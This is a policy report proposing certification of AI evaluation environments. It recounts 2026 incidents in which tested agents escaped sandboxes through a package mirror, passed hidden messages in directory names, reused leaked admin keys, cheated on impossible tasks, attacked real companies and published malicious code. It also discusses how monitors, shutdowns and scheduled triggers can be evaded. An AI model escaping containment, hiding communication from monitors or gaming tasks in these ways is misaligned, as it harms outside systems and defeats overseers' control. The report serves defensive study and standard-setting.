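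Simple configuration mistakes still deserve attention. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. It found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its sandbox software.

### Solvable tasks and clear instructions

Of the six, only Anthropic requires testers to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. The omission from the other lists is surprising, because difficult or impossible tasks played some part in all of the summer's incidents. AISI has reconsidered the design of its evaluations, which may include checking whether tasks are solvable.

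Meeting the requirement would take a lot of skilled work for a benchmark like ExploitGym. The surest proof that a task is solvable is a working solution, but in OpenAI's attempts no model solved 198 of the tasks. Dropping those tasks would remove the impossible ones along with any that are just very hard, which evaluators need to measure the strongest models, so someone with the right skills would have to examine each unsolved task.

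Anthropic's experience with its training environments suggests how much work this can involve. In April it stopped changing those environments for about a month to rebuild the system that runs them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and ways to cheat, and it required each repaired environment to be "re-certified" before a training run could use it again. Although this check was internal, it is the nearest thing to certification in these documents. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in use too long.

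The US agencies and Anthropic both want instructions to state the scope of a test. Anthropic asks that every prompt list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. It also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the second sentence is false, and a model that believes it may conclude that a real website is part of the simulation.

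*Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board knowingly broke the rules, which supports this warning. Clear instructions take almost no effort to write and may prevent some misunderstandings, but they can't replace a barrier.

### Who watches the agents

Anthropic wants its partners to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules, but it must be given the scope of the test. When a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

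OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it concluded this, and written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing.

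One of the US agencies' practices is to check and protect the monitors themselves. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that their guidance also cautions against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because agents produce more data than people can read.

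Lu would use simple controls for fixed rules that can be enforced without understanding what the agent is trying to do, such as a ban on connections to the public internet. Checking that an agent has obeyed a rule can be easier than solving its task, which Lu calls "solve-verify asymmetry". For actions that need more judgement, several supervisors (people, AI systems or both) would assess the possible consequences separately before comparing their conclusions. This takes time and money, so evaluators should decide in advance which actions need more than one opinion.

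### Stopping a run

OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts is the most specific. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it contacts them at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If each step took the full 30 minutes, agents could continue for about an hour, enough time for nearly 300 automated actions at the average rate of the attack on Hugging Face. A one-hour response would still have been much faster than the actual one, which took days.

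The rule might also have changed what happened on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff correctly identified the agents' activity but let the run continue. Because the alert was not false, the rule would have required them to pause the run. However, it might not have applied, because OpenAI describes it as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning, and the June alert came from a security tool that detected agents scanning the network. OpenAI is developing a separate set of triggers that would include security signals.

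Ending the agent's own process may not be enough, because the agent may have delegated work, scheduled a later action or started a program that keeps running. Lu describes a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so shutting down the agent triggers the task. In Lu's coordinated shutdown, the environment keeps a protected record of everything each agent starts. The shutdown controller uses this record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access, and it disables triggers like the one Lu describes before it stops the agent. Coordinated shutdown cannot recover information that has already left the environment.

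*Securing AI testing environments* advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. Johnson reports that the US guidance also asks executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes more sense for restarting a project than for pausing one in an emergency, when waiting for an executive could delay the response.

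The US guidance also recommends verifying and strengthening containment before restarting evaluations. A thorough check of the whole boundary before OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations in July could have found that the package mirror still gave agents a way out, even if it missed the particular flaw they used.

### Who verifies the controls

Lu proposes an independent verifier for each control. To check a network control, for instance, the verifier would use a separately collected record of the traffic to see whether the control blocked a test connection. Neither the agents nor the control could change the evidence or the criteria. The environment would keep the result with a record of the configuration in use, and the verifier would repeat the check after any change that might affect the control. That could make it possible to repair one part of an environment without examining everything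 again. The verifier has to be independent only of the control, so it could still work for the company running the test.

NIST, NSA and CISA go further and recommend partnering with independent external auditors and evaluators. Some critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established security companies. OpenAI did bring in CrowdStrike, a large security company, to validate its main findings about the Hugging Face incident. But CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood all examined what had gone wrong, so their work is not evidence that OpenAI's new controls are effective.

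Outside reviewers also need good records, but Anthropic's practices for partners do not specify how long to keep transcripts or who should hold them, even though Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old transcripts. A partner could follow every practice and later be unable to show an auditor what happened.

### What an outsider could test

An outsider with access to the environment could check many of these requirements. They could try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, both directly and through every service the sandbox can reach. They could search for keys that should not be there, and leave a file in one run to see whether an agent in another could read it. They could read the prompts to check that they state the scope. They could test the monitoring by carrying out a harmless forbidden action and timing the response, and test the shutdown procedure with a drill that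 includes a scheduled task and a program that restarts itself.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is harder to test because it depends on what people do under pressure. Staff may respond faster if they expect a drill, so records of how they handled real alerts would be better evidence.

Other requirements are so vague that two inspectors could reach different answers. The US agencies want agents to have only the access "necessary" for their tasks, and Anthropic wants a "hardened" sandbox. An inspector would need to know which tasks justify which access, and what kind of attack the sandbox has to withstand.

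Several of the published measures were still plans. OpenAI was developing tools to halt evaluations across the company and to end a run automatically if nobody answered an alert. Its promise to monitor every workload with tools was still a goal. The US agencies ask each organisation to score the severity of incidents, but list severity scores among the subjects that need further work.

The American guidance may become more precise. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people held in May, before the summer's disclosures. The planned work includes updating NIST's general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, improving how organisations monitor systems and collect evidence, and clarifying how duties are divided between the companies that develop a model and those that deploy or use it.

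## A worked set of certification requirements, tried on the 2026 incidents

Nobody appears to have published a protection profile for AI evaluation environments. The profile below is this report's illustration of what one might contain, and no standards body has reviewed it. It covers tests of hacking ability and turns the advice governments and AI developers gave after the 2026 incidents into requirements an outside examiner could check.

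### Boundary, threat and assumptions

The boundary includes everything the tested agents can reach, directly or through another machine, regardless of who owns it. In doubtful cases, a component is inside the boundary if an agent that took it over could open a new connection, change a score or alter a record.

By that rule, OpenAI's package mirror and the machines that Irregular supplied to Anthropic are inside the boundary. The cloud accounts that control the network also belong inside. According to OpenAI, agents that had broken into its cloud systems on 19 July set up public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines, and may have exposed part of its infrastructure. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) compares the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures and concludes that the evaluation environment is part of the security boundary.

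The threat is the model under test, running as thousands of agents at once with some or all of its safeguards off. The agents may work for many hours, find unpublished flaws and cooperate through anything they share. They may attack the tasks, the grader and the logs as well as the outside world. Singh and colleagues also include attacks on a sandbox's evidence in their threat model. The profile leaves out dishonest employees and outsiders who want to steal the model, because ordinary security schemes already cover them.

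The operator may assume that its staff are honest, that the hardware works as documented and that the developer has accurately described the model and its safeguards. It must not assume that the network is disconnected, that agents will obey instructions or that a partner has checked its own machines. It must also plan for unknown flaws in all its software.

Common Criteria has a similar rule for products built from separately examined parts. Under the methodology in Common Criteria (2022), the laboratory must confirm that what examiners of one part assumed about the others is true of the finished product. If they assumed a service would be off but it is on in the finished product, the laboratory must reconsider the weaknesses it had ruled out. Anthropic and Irregular had this kind of mismatch over internet access.

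### Ten requirements

| Claim | Requirement | What the operator must show | Evidence for the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Complete map | A list of every service, login and outside connection that agents could reach, with an owner for each | The examiner's own scan of the running environment; written agreement from each partner |
| Containment | Two barriers | Two separately managed controls block every unapproved connection, and agents can change neither | Connection attempts from the sandbox and through each service, with each control switched off in turn |
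| Containment | Contained services | An agent that takes over a supporting service gains no new way out | The examiner receives administrator control of each service and tries to get out |
| Containment | Separate runs | Nothing an agent leaves behind is available to another run | Markers hidden in files, names, caches and accounts, then searched for from a new run |
| Containment | Justified exceptions | Any live internet access has a stated purpose, a short list of sites and approval from outside the test team, renewed for each model | The dated decision; a test of what agents can send to each site |
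| Containment | Prompt stop | Monitors block forbidden actions, and an unexplained alert stops the run | Unannounced drills; records of real alerts |
| Measurement | Clear, solvable tasks | Prompts state the true limits, and each task has a solution within them | Working solutions or a specialist's analysis for a random sample |
| Measurement | Sound grading | Only the intended solution scores, and agents can't alter the target or the grader | Empty, wrong and stolen answers; an attempt to replace the target |
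| Measurement | Stated conditions | Starting access, tools, budget and defences match the claim the score will support | A check from the agent's starting position; trial runs with larger budgets |
| Records | Protected records | Logs and settings are complete, out of the agents' reach and kept for a fixed time | A comparison with separately recorded network traffic; retrieval of an old run |

The profile deals with unknown flaws through its test for contained services. The examiner is given control of a service, such as a package mirror, to see what an agent could do with it. This is much quicker than having the examiner attack the mirror, which might go on for months and find nothing.

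The test for separate runs has to cover more than files. After OpenAI rebuilt its mirror in early July, agents wrote messages in directory names instead of files. An examiner who looked only for shared files could have approved the rebuilt mirror.

OpenAI reports that from 9 July agents also got the mirror to store their own software under the name of a trusted CyberGym target. If OpenAI's system had then started a target under that name, an agent would have been attacking a machine that already ran its code, and could have completed the task without the intended attack. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the false copy.

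Checking all 898 tasks in ExploitGym would take a long time, but a small sample can reveal a widespread fault. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, which is the low end of METR's estimate, a random sample of ten would miss the problem less than 3% of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). But even if 60 sampled tasks were all sound, nearly 5% of the full set could still be broken. Under Common Criteria, errors in a sample cast doubt on the whole set, and correcting only those errors may not be enough. An operator that repaired only the sampled tasks would therefore have to submit a larger sample.

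### Three levels of examination

All ten requirements apply at every level. The level determines how thoroughly the examiner checks them. It depends on the model's hacking ability and how far the evaluator has reduced the model's safeguards.

| Model's known ability | Safeguards on | Some safeguards off | All safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't complete an attack on a weakly defended test network | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
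| Can complete such an attack | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Can find new flaws or break into a hardened network | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 |

At Level 1, the examiner runs the checks listed for each requirement. At Level 2, specialists also spend several weeks attacking the environment with the help of a strong released model. Level 3 adds a review of the code and settings of everything on the boundary. It also requires the model that the evaluator plans to test to attack a copy of the environment, with as many agents and as large a budget as in the real test.

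Evaluators don't know a new model's ability until they have tested it. The profile therefore places an untested model in the next stricter row of the table than its predecessor, unless the predecessor is already in the strictest row. Nearly every new model from the leading developers would start at Level 3 once its safeguards were off. OpenAI's and AISI's July tests would both have been at that level. The early Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems in January might have needed only Level 2, but its test environment would have failed at any level because it had an open internet connection.

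### When the tested model is the attacker

The certifier of an environment for dangerous-capability evaluations has to judge whether it will contain the model before anyone knows how strong an attacker the model is. The evaluation is meant to find that out. This problem does not arise in an ordinary product evaluation, where the laboratory imitates an attacker of a chosen strength.

Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model attack the environment beforehand. This solves part of the problem, but the trial itself needs a safe place to run. One solution is to put a copy of the whole environment inside a much simpler outer shell, with no package mirror, no shared services and no connection except to the model. The shell would be no use for measuring hacking ability by itself, but an examiner could check it far more thoroughly than the environment inside it. The model might still hold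 back during the trial, so a trial without an escape is better evidence against easy escapes than against difficult ones.

The attacker's nature also causes problems for Common Criteria attack scoring. In the earlier example, a three-week attack by one expert scored 21 points. The next table rescores that attack for 100 agents, each as skilled and fast as the expert.

| Factor | One human expert | 100 agents | Reason for the change |
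|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | Every copy of the model has it |
| Time | 4 | 1 | The agents divide the work |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | The agents still need the restricted documents |
| Access | 4 | 0 | The evaluator gives the agents access |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | The evaluator supplies the computers, and the agents write their own programs |
| Total | 21 | 4 | |

The agents can't divide all of the work, because some steps depend on earlier ones. If a share *s* of the work must be done in sequence, a job that takes one expert time *T* takes *n* agents *T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). If *s* is one-fifth, 100 agents would finish three weeks' work in about 4.4 days, which scores 1 point. An environment that met AVA_VAN.4 against the human expert would fail every grade against the agents.

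Giving expertise no points is debatable, because the methodology, read strictly, scores the skill an attack requires, and this attack still requires an expert's. But the points make sense mainly because experts are scarce, and Common Criteria also recognises that freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out attacks. If expertise kept its 6 points, the total would be 10, enough for only AVA_VAN.2.

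With expertise, access and equipment at zero, only time and knowledge can add points. The old bands then require the environment to hold out for a very long time:

| Grade | Points needed | Time to break in, if public information is enough | Time to break in, if agents need restricted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.2 | 10 | More than 2 months | More than 1 month |
| AVA_VAN.3 | 14 | More than 4 months | More than 3 months |
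| AVA_VAN.4 | 20 | Unattainable | More than 5 months |
| AVA_VAN.5 | 25 | Unattainable | Unattainable |

These times are for the whole group of agents. If a fifth of the work must be done in sequence, four months for 100 agents equals about 19 months for one expert. An environment built from well-documented public software could never reach AVA_VAN.4, because time alone adds at most 19 points to the score.

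OpenAI's rebuilt mirror fell far short of the requirement. It went online early on 6 July, and agents reached an outside website through it less than two days later. On the assumptions above, and with only public information about the mirror's software, that attack scores 1, the same as the methodology's example of a layman guessing a short pass number.

A scale that fails almost every environment doesn't distinguish good ones from bad ones. A scheme for AI could replace estimates of human effort with measurements of how many agents attacked the environment, how large a budget they had, and how many separate barriers they defeated before one escaped. The result would hold only for models no stronger than the one used in the attack.

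Operators have some control over access. Under the existing method, an attack doesn't count if it needs more time than the attacker has. ExploitGym normally gives an agent two hours, so no agent could complete a four-hour attack if every run started clean and left nothing behind. At OpenAI, agents could continue one another's work. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found a key that earlier agents had left in the mirror and used it to regain administrator control. Keeping runs separate would have made each agent start from the beginning.

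### Whether an examiner would have caught the faults

The profile draws on the same incidents it is tested against here, which gives it an unfair advantage. The exercise can suggest which faults an examiner could have found, but not how well the profile would do on faults nobody has seen yet. Siddik also cautions that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures don't establish a common technical cause or show how often such incidents happen.

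| Fault | Requirement | Would an examiner probably have caught it? | What would still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from May: agents shared a message board | Separate runs | Yes, because a shared login let every agent write to the mirror | Agents could have looked for less obvious channels |
| OpenAI, June: staff let a run continue after an alert | Prompt stop | Perhaps, if a drill showed that nobody had to stop the run | Staff could misjudge an alert unlike those in the drills |
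| OpenAI, July: agents used an unknown flaw in the mirror | Contained services; two barriers | Not the flaw, but probably the way out | Agents could still have taken over the mirror and corrupted scores |
| OpenAI, July: many tasks were impossible | Clear, solvable tasks | Yes, from a small sample | Agents would still have cheated on tasks that were merely very hard |
| Anthropic and Irregular, from January: the internet was open | Complete map; two barriers | Almost certainly, if it was open on the day | A later change could have opened it again |
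| AISI, July: the internet was open by design | Justified exceptions; prompt stop | Yes, but someone might have approved the access | Agents could have misused the approved sites |
| AISI, Zero Energy: a router was misconfigured | Stated conditions | Perhaps, with a check from the agent's starting position | The test would still have had no human defenders |

An examiner who controlled OpenAI's mirror would have found that it could fetch material from the internet, which was its purpose. Limiting it to public package registries would have blocked the direct route to Hugging Face, but agents can also do harm through a registry, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious code on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. To pass, OpenAI would probably have had to load the packages in advance and cut the mirror's outside connection. OpenAI says it has since removed the mirror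 from its research containers.

Some of the July failures were more ordinary. On 19 July, agents used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to get from one of the mirror's containers to the host machine. An examiner checking for missing security updates should have noticed the flaw.

At Irregular, a single test from inside the sandbox would have revealed the connection if it had been open from the start. But if someone opened it by mistake after the examination, the environment could have kept a valid certificate while Claude attacked real companies.

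A quick response would not have prevented all of the harm. Anthropic says the Mythos 5 package was public for only about an hour, but real systems ran it in that time. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records, and stopping the run would not have restored them. The monitor therefore has to block such actions before they happen. Anthropic found in later tests that its new blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. They could also have acted early, because the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours and Mythos 5 spent part of its run trying to get a phone number and an email address before it could publish anything.

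AISI's case is harder because its environment worked as planned. An examiner can confirm that someone approved a risk but can't decide how much risk the institute should take. The profile would have required AISI to make a new decision for Mythos 5, but AISI might still have kept the connection open.

The environment would have failed on other grounds, because it lacked live monitoring and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, explicit limits on what agents could do online. If AISI had added both and kept the open access, it might have stopped the activity on 25 July instead of 28 July, though perhaps not before the first harmful action.

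A stricter profile could rule out certifying any Level 3 environment with open internet access. Some realistic tests would then have to run uncertified. That might be better than certifying them, since a certificate could make a test known to be risky look safe.

### When a certificate should lapse

Common Criteria distinguishes the assurance a product has at the end of an examination from the work of maintaining that assurance in use. Maintenance may be the larger task for evaluation environments. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looks important to the person making it. A certificate would therefore need to specify conditions under which it ends early.

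| Event | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| A changed setting or a security fix | Suspended until automated checks pass; the operator then informs the certifier |
| A new supporting service or partner | Lapses until the examiner has tested the addition |
| A more capable model or fewer safeguards | Lapses if the level rises; otherwise suspended until a new escape trial |
| New tasks or a new grader | Lapses for measurement only |
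| An escape or an unexplained alert | Suspended immediately |
| A year since the last full examination | Lapses |

Security fixes face the lightest requirements so that operators have no reason to delay them. An operator could install a fix at once, run the checks and resume testing the same day. A redesign of the network boundary would count as a new service, even if the change to the settings file were small.

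Under Common Criteria, a more capable model can already be grounds for re-examination. When a laboratory examines a combination of certified parts, it can normally skip weaknesses that were public before the original examination, but it must reconsider them if new technology has made them significantly easier to exploit. A model that can turn an obscure flaw into a working attack overnight is that kind of technology, so an examiner would have to reconsider every weakness that the last examination dismissed as too difficult to exploit.

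The certifier would also have to look at how the developer trained the model. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its training in persistence and teamwork made it far more dangerous in July. A rule based on size or product name would have treated the two models alike. The safest rule is to require an escape trial for each newly trained version, although a developer that tests many versions a week would need to automate most of the trial.

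### Yearly examinations and checks before every run

If examinations are yearly, a fault that appears at a random time will remain for six months on average before an examiner has a chance to find it. Claude had unintended internet access in Irregular's environments for about that long before Anthropic noticed.

Automated checks before every run could limit exposure to a single run, but only for the faults they test for. They can readily find an open connection, a shared login or a task whose target is offline. They are much less likely to detect that it has become dangerous to place so much trust in a package mirror, or that a grader rewards the wrong skill. An examiner with several weeks and some imagination might notice both.

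A passed check can also give false confidence. On 6 July, hours after OpenAI's rebuilt mirror went online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. A check that repeated those attempts would have passed, but agents got out about 35 hours later by other means. OpenAI is now adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, and tripwires that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. The tripwires help because OpenAI doesn't need to know an agent's route in advance.

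The two methods would work best together, with the yearly examination also testing the automated checks. The examiner could secretly open a connection, plant a shared file or break a task, then see whether the next check detected the change. Lu's independent verifier would suit the automated checks. A certificate would then be valid for a run only if the operator had a record of a check passed just before it.

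This arrangement would be weaker if operators could change the checks whenever one failed, so the examiner would have to approve the list of checks and any later removals. Operators could add new checks without approval.

### Anthropic's re-certification of its training environments

Anthropic tried something similar in the spring of 2026 on its own training environments, which are the tasks, tools and automatic rewards from which Claude learns by trial and error. They resemble evaluation environments, and a fault in one can teach the model to cheat as well as give it a wrong score.

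According to Anthropic, the trouble was visible by February, when Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the responsible environments. By spring, its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge each one that the automated review flagged. The company also found that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

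These problems led to the month-long freeze in April. While Anthropic rebuilt the underlying system, it wrote a specification that every environment and reward had to meet, and environment owners tested and repaired their environments for re-certification.

Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments, even though it had already been reviewing them automatically. If a test used 20 environments and each had an independent 10% chance of a fault, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was faulty. Evaluation environments may have a different rate, but nobody seems to have measured it.

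The month-long freeze also suggests that a large developer can examine many environments faster than a Common Criteria laboratory usually examines one product. Anthropic's reviewers had advantages that an outside examiner would lack, because the environments' owners were colleagues who had stopped making changes and could repair faults immediately. The reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings, so Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing them. An outside certifier could require a second opinion before anyone dismissed a warning.

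Anthropic believes that this work may have prevented worse incidents. To test the effect of faulty environments, it trained a model on 80 real ones that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model without that training misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that faults in training environments matter, but it doesn't measure how many of those faults re-certification removes.

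After the July disclosures, Anthropic again paused the higher-risk training environments it had approved in the spring, this time for several weeks to add live monitoring. At the end of August, some were still waiting for a person to review them. The company had a new reason to worry about its models' behaviour, and environments it had been willing to use in June no longer seemed safe enough.

The re-certification was also limited to training. Anthropic acknowledges that its wider security effort that spring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". In April, while Anthropic's staff were repairing training environments, Claude was already attacking a real company from a test environment that Irregular had supplied.

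## Who could certify, and what could be done instead

No organisation appears to have offered to certify evaluation environments. A certifier would need people who understand how AI agents attack, independence from the organisations it examined, access to systems their owners keep secret, and enough staff to keep up with new models. Every existing candidate fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

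| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Access to secret systems | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institutes | Strong on AI agents and tests | Run evaluations themselves; need developers' goodwill | Good, but often voluntary | Moderate in Britain, smaller elsewhere |
| Cybersecurity agencies | Strong on containment, weaker on measurement | No commercial pressure, but their own interest in hacking tools | Good, with cleared staff | Stretched by other duties |
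| Private testing laboratories | Strong on examining products; few know AI agents | Customers usually pay them | By contract | Could grow with demand |
| Industry bodies | Members know the most | Members would judge one another | Whatever members agree to share | Suited to writing standards, less to inspection |

### National AI institutes

AISI is probably the best qualified of the institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, far more than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that institutes may also have national security information that AI developers lack. This would help them judge what a capable attacker might try.

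AISI's access to new models depends on other people's decisions. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, the White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days. During that time, a British certifier could still have checked an environment's network settings, but could not have tested whether the new models could escape from it. Each developer produces a model about every two months, so 17 days is more than a quarter of the time that a model is its developer's newest.

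CAISI has a firmer position with American companies. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, including in classified environments. These agreements give CAISI access to models but would not necessarily let it inspect a company's sandboxes.

CEPA also warns that companies could face different standards in different countries. A supplier such as Irregular, which works for several developers, might then need a separate certificate for each country. Mutual recognition, as under Common Criteria, would reduce the duplication, but governments would first have to agree on the requirements.

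### Cybersecurity agencies

The US government has already given its security agencies a role in testing models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review before release and classified benchmarks run by the NSA, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). In August the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do, and the framework reportedly left out open models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anyone can download open models and run them without the developer's safeguards.

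These agencies know a lot about keeping attackers in or out. The NSA also manages NIAP, the US Common Criteria scheme, so it has experience supervising laboratories. It is less likely to know whether a grader accepts wrong answers or a token budget is too small. Hiring could also be difficult. The order directed the government to recruit more cybersecurity staff through a programme called the US Tech Force, which had hired only 10 people by late May, according to Defense One (2026).

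Secrecy could undermine the value of an agency's certificate. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that a secret testing regime fails at its most basic purpose, building public trust. An agency would have good reason not to publish a sandbox's weak points, but it could publish the certificate's scope, level and date. Some readers would still distrust the certificate because they remember the NSA's part in the Dual EC random number generator.

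### Private laboratories and industry bodies

Common Criteria laboratories know how to examine a product and document the result, but few have worked with AI agents. AI evaluation specialists are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models, with roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. They suggest that specialists and larger firms work together, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole examination. A security laboratory could lead the examination of an environment and hire an AI evaluator to check the tasks and grader.

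Developers would also worry about keeping their secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that people who review several AI companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Brundage and colleagues propose remedies from other industries, such as having examiners work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. These measures are easier to apply to an environment than to a model, since an examiner can attack a package mirror without seeing how the developer trained the agents that use it.

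The AI Evaluator Forum is the main industry body for evaluators. It began in December 2025 with eight members, including METR, RAND and Transluce, and promotes AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations. Its members know where tests go wrong, so they would be useful authors of a protection profile. But many of them would need certificates themselves, and the British banks' trade association's approval of PIN entry devices showed the risk of letting an industry approve its own equipment.

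Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. A sensible division of work for evaluation environments would have evaluators and developers draft the requirements, an accredited laboratory examine the environment, and a body like this one supervise the laboratory and decide whether to issue the certificate. No candidate would then need all four qualities, though the supervising body would still need enough experts to recognise a poor examination.

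### When the tester is also the judge

An institute that runs evaluations has a stake in what counts as a safe environment. Strict rules on internet access, for example, would have applied to AISI's own cyber tests, where open access was standard until July. AISI also writes and publishes sandbox tools for Inspect, and has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt them, so as a certifier it would often be examining its own work. It might miss a flaw in those tools for the same reason their developers did.

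An institute also depends on the companies whose environments it would judge. Brundage and colleagues warn that outside assessors may soften their findings because they need developers to give them access to future models. AISI would face that pressure if it considered refusing OpenAI a certificate shortly before asking to test the company's next model.

Private evaluators have similar conflicts of interest. The simplest rule would bar any organisation from certifying its own environment, its own software or the environment of a company that supplies it with models. That would exclude nearly everyone who has experience now, so a scheme might have to let them advise on an examination but not decide its result.

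Britain could ask its National Cyber Security Centre to examine AISI. But the centre helped AISI with the security work that followed the July incident, so different staff or another country's agency would have to do the examination.

### Who should pay

Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the vendor pays the laboratory and can therefore choose a lenient one. Under its new audit requirements, Illinois will also let AI developers pay their auditors. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider such a rule necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still hope a favourable report will bring more work.

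Other professions treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A laboratory that examined only AI environments and charged every customer the same would need at least ten customers to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit. There may not be enough large developers and evaluators to support several such laboratories.

METR protects its independence by refusing payment for some of its work. Redwood Research notes that it and METR took no money from OpenAI for their joint investigation. This approach relies on donors and would be hard to sustain for routine yearly examinations.

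Brundage and colleagues list insurers, industry levies and funds run by a regulator as possible sources of funding, but recommend none of them yet because evidence about how well they work is limited. A levy seems the best fit for evaluation environments. If a scheme examined 20 environments a year at $500,000 each, five developers could cover the $10 million by paying $2 million each. Small suppliers and nonprofits would then pay nothing directly. The supervising body could assign the laboratories so that nobody could choose a lenient examiner. Developers might still press for a small levy, which would lead to short examinations.

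### Accrediting the testing organisation

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. Laboratories that do Common Criteria and FIPS 140 testing already have to meet it. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), sends assessors to check that a laboratory has competent staff and suitable equipment, proves that its methods work, keeps adequate records, estimates the uncertainty of its results and deals with errors. Accreditation covers named kinds of test. A laboratory usually also has to compare its results with those of other laboratories, for instance by testing identical samples.

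Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something close to this for Britain. AISI would help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure, and UKAS would "certify" the firms that met them, though UKAS would normally call this accreditation. Government buyers would get a list of approved suppliers, and the firms could use their status to win private work.

The strongest argument for accreditation is that it can remain in place through many changes of model and software. Under a flexible scope, an accredited laboratory can adapt its methods without asking for approval each time, provided it validates the changes. ISO/IEC 17025 also suits measurement, and an assessor could confirm that an evaluator's reports routinely included the details that OpenAI asks for in its playbook. Several evaluators could also test the same model on the same tasks, and a large difference between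 their scores would suggest a fault in at least one of their environments.

ISO/IEC 17025 is weaker on containment. It covers whether a laboratory's surroundings could spoil its results, but not whether its tests could harm people outside it, and an earlier edition explicitly excluded laboratory safety. An AI scheme would have to add its own containment rules, and assessors would need to test them on a live environment. The standard also allows a company's in-house laboratory to gain accreditation if it manages the risk of bias, so OpenAI's own evaluation team could qualify. Accreditation would help make the team's tests more consistent, but it would not make the team independent.

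### High-containment biological laboratories

Governments already approve facilities to handle dangerous materials without certifying that the materials are safe. Biologists divide laboratories into four biosafety levels, with sealed rooms and filtered air at the higher ones. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it holds any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins. The registration lists the pathogens, rooms and work, and lasts up to three years. The FBI checks the people who will have access, government inspectors visit, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release.

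A laboratory's registration to work with anthrax reflects a judgement that it can do so in particular rooms. It doesn't make anthrax less deadly. For an AI environment, the equivalent of the list of permitted pathogens would be a limit on which models it may hold. Nobody seems to have developed this comparison into a proposal for evaluation environments.

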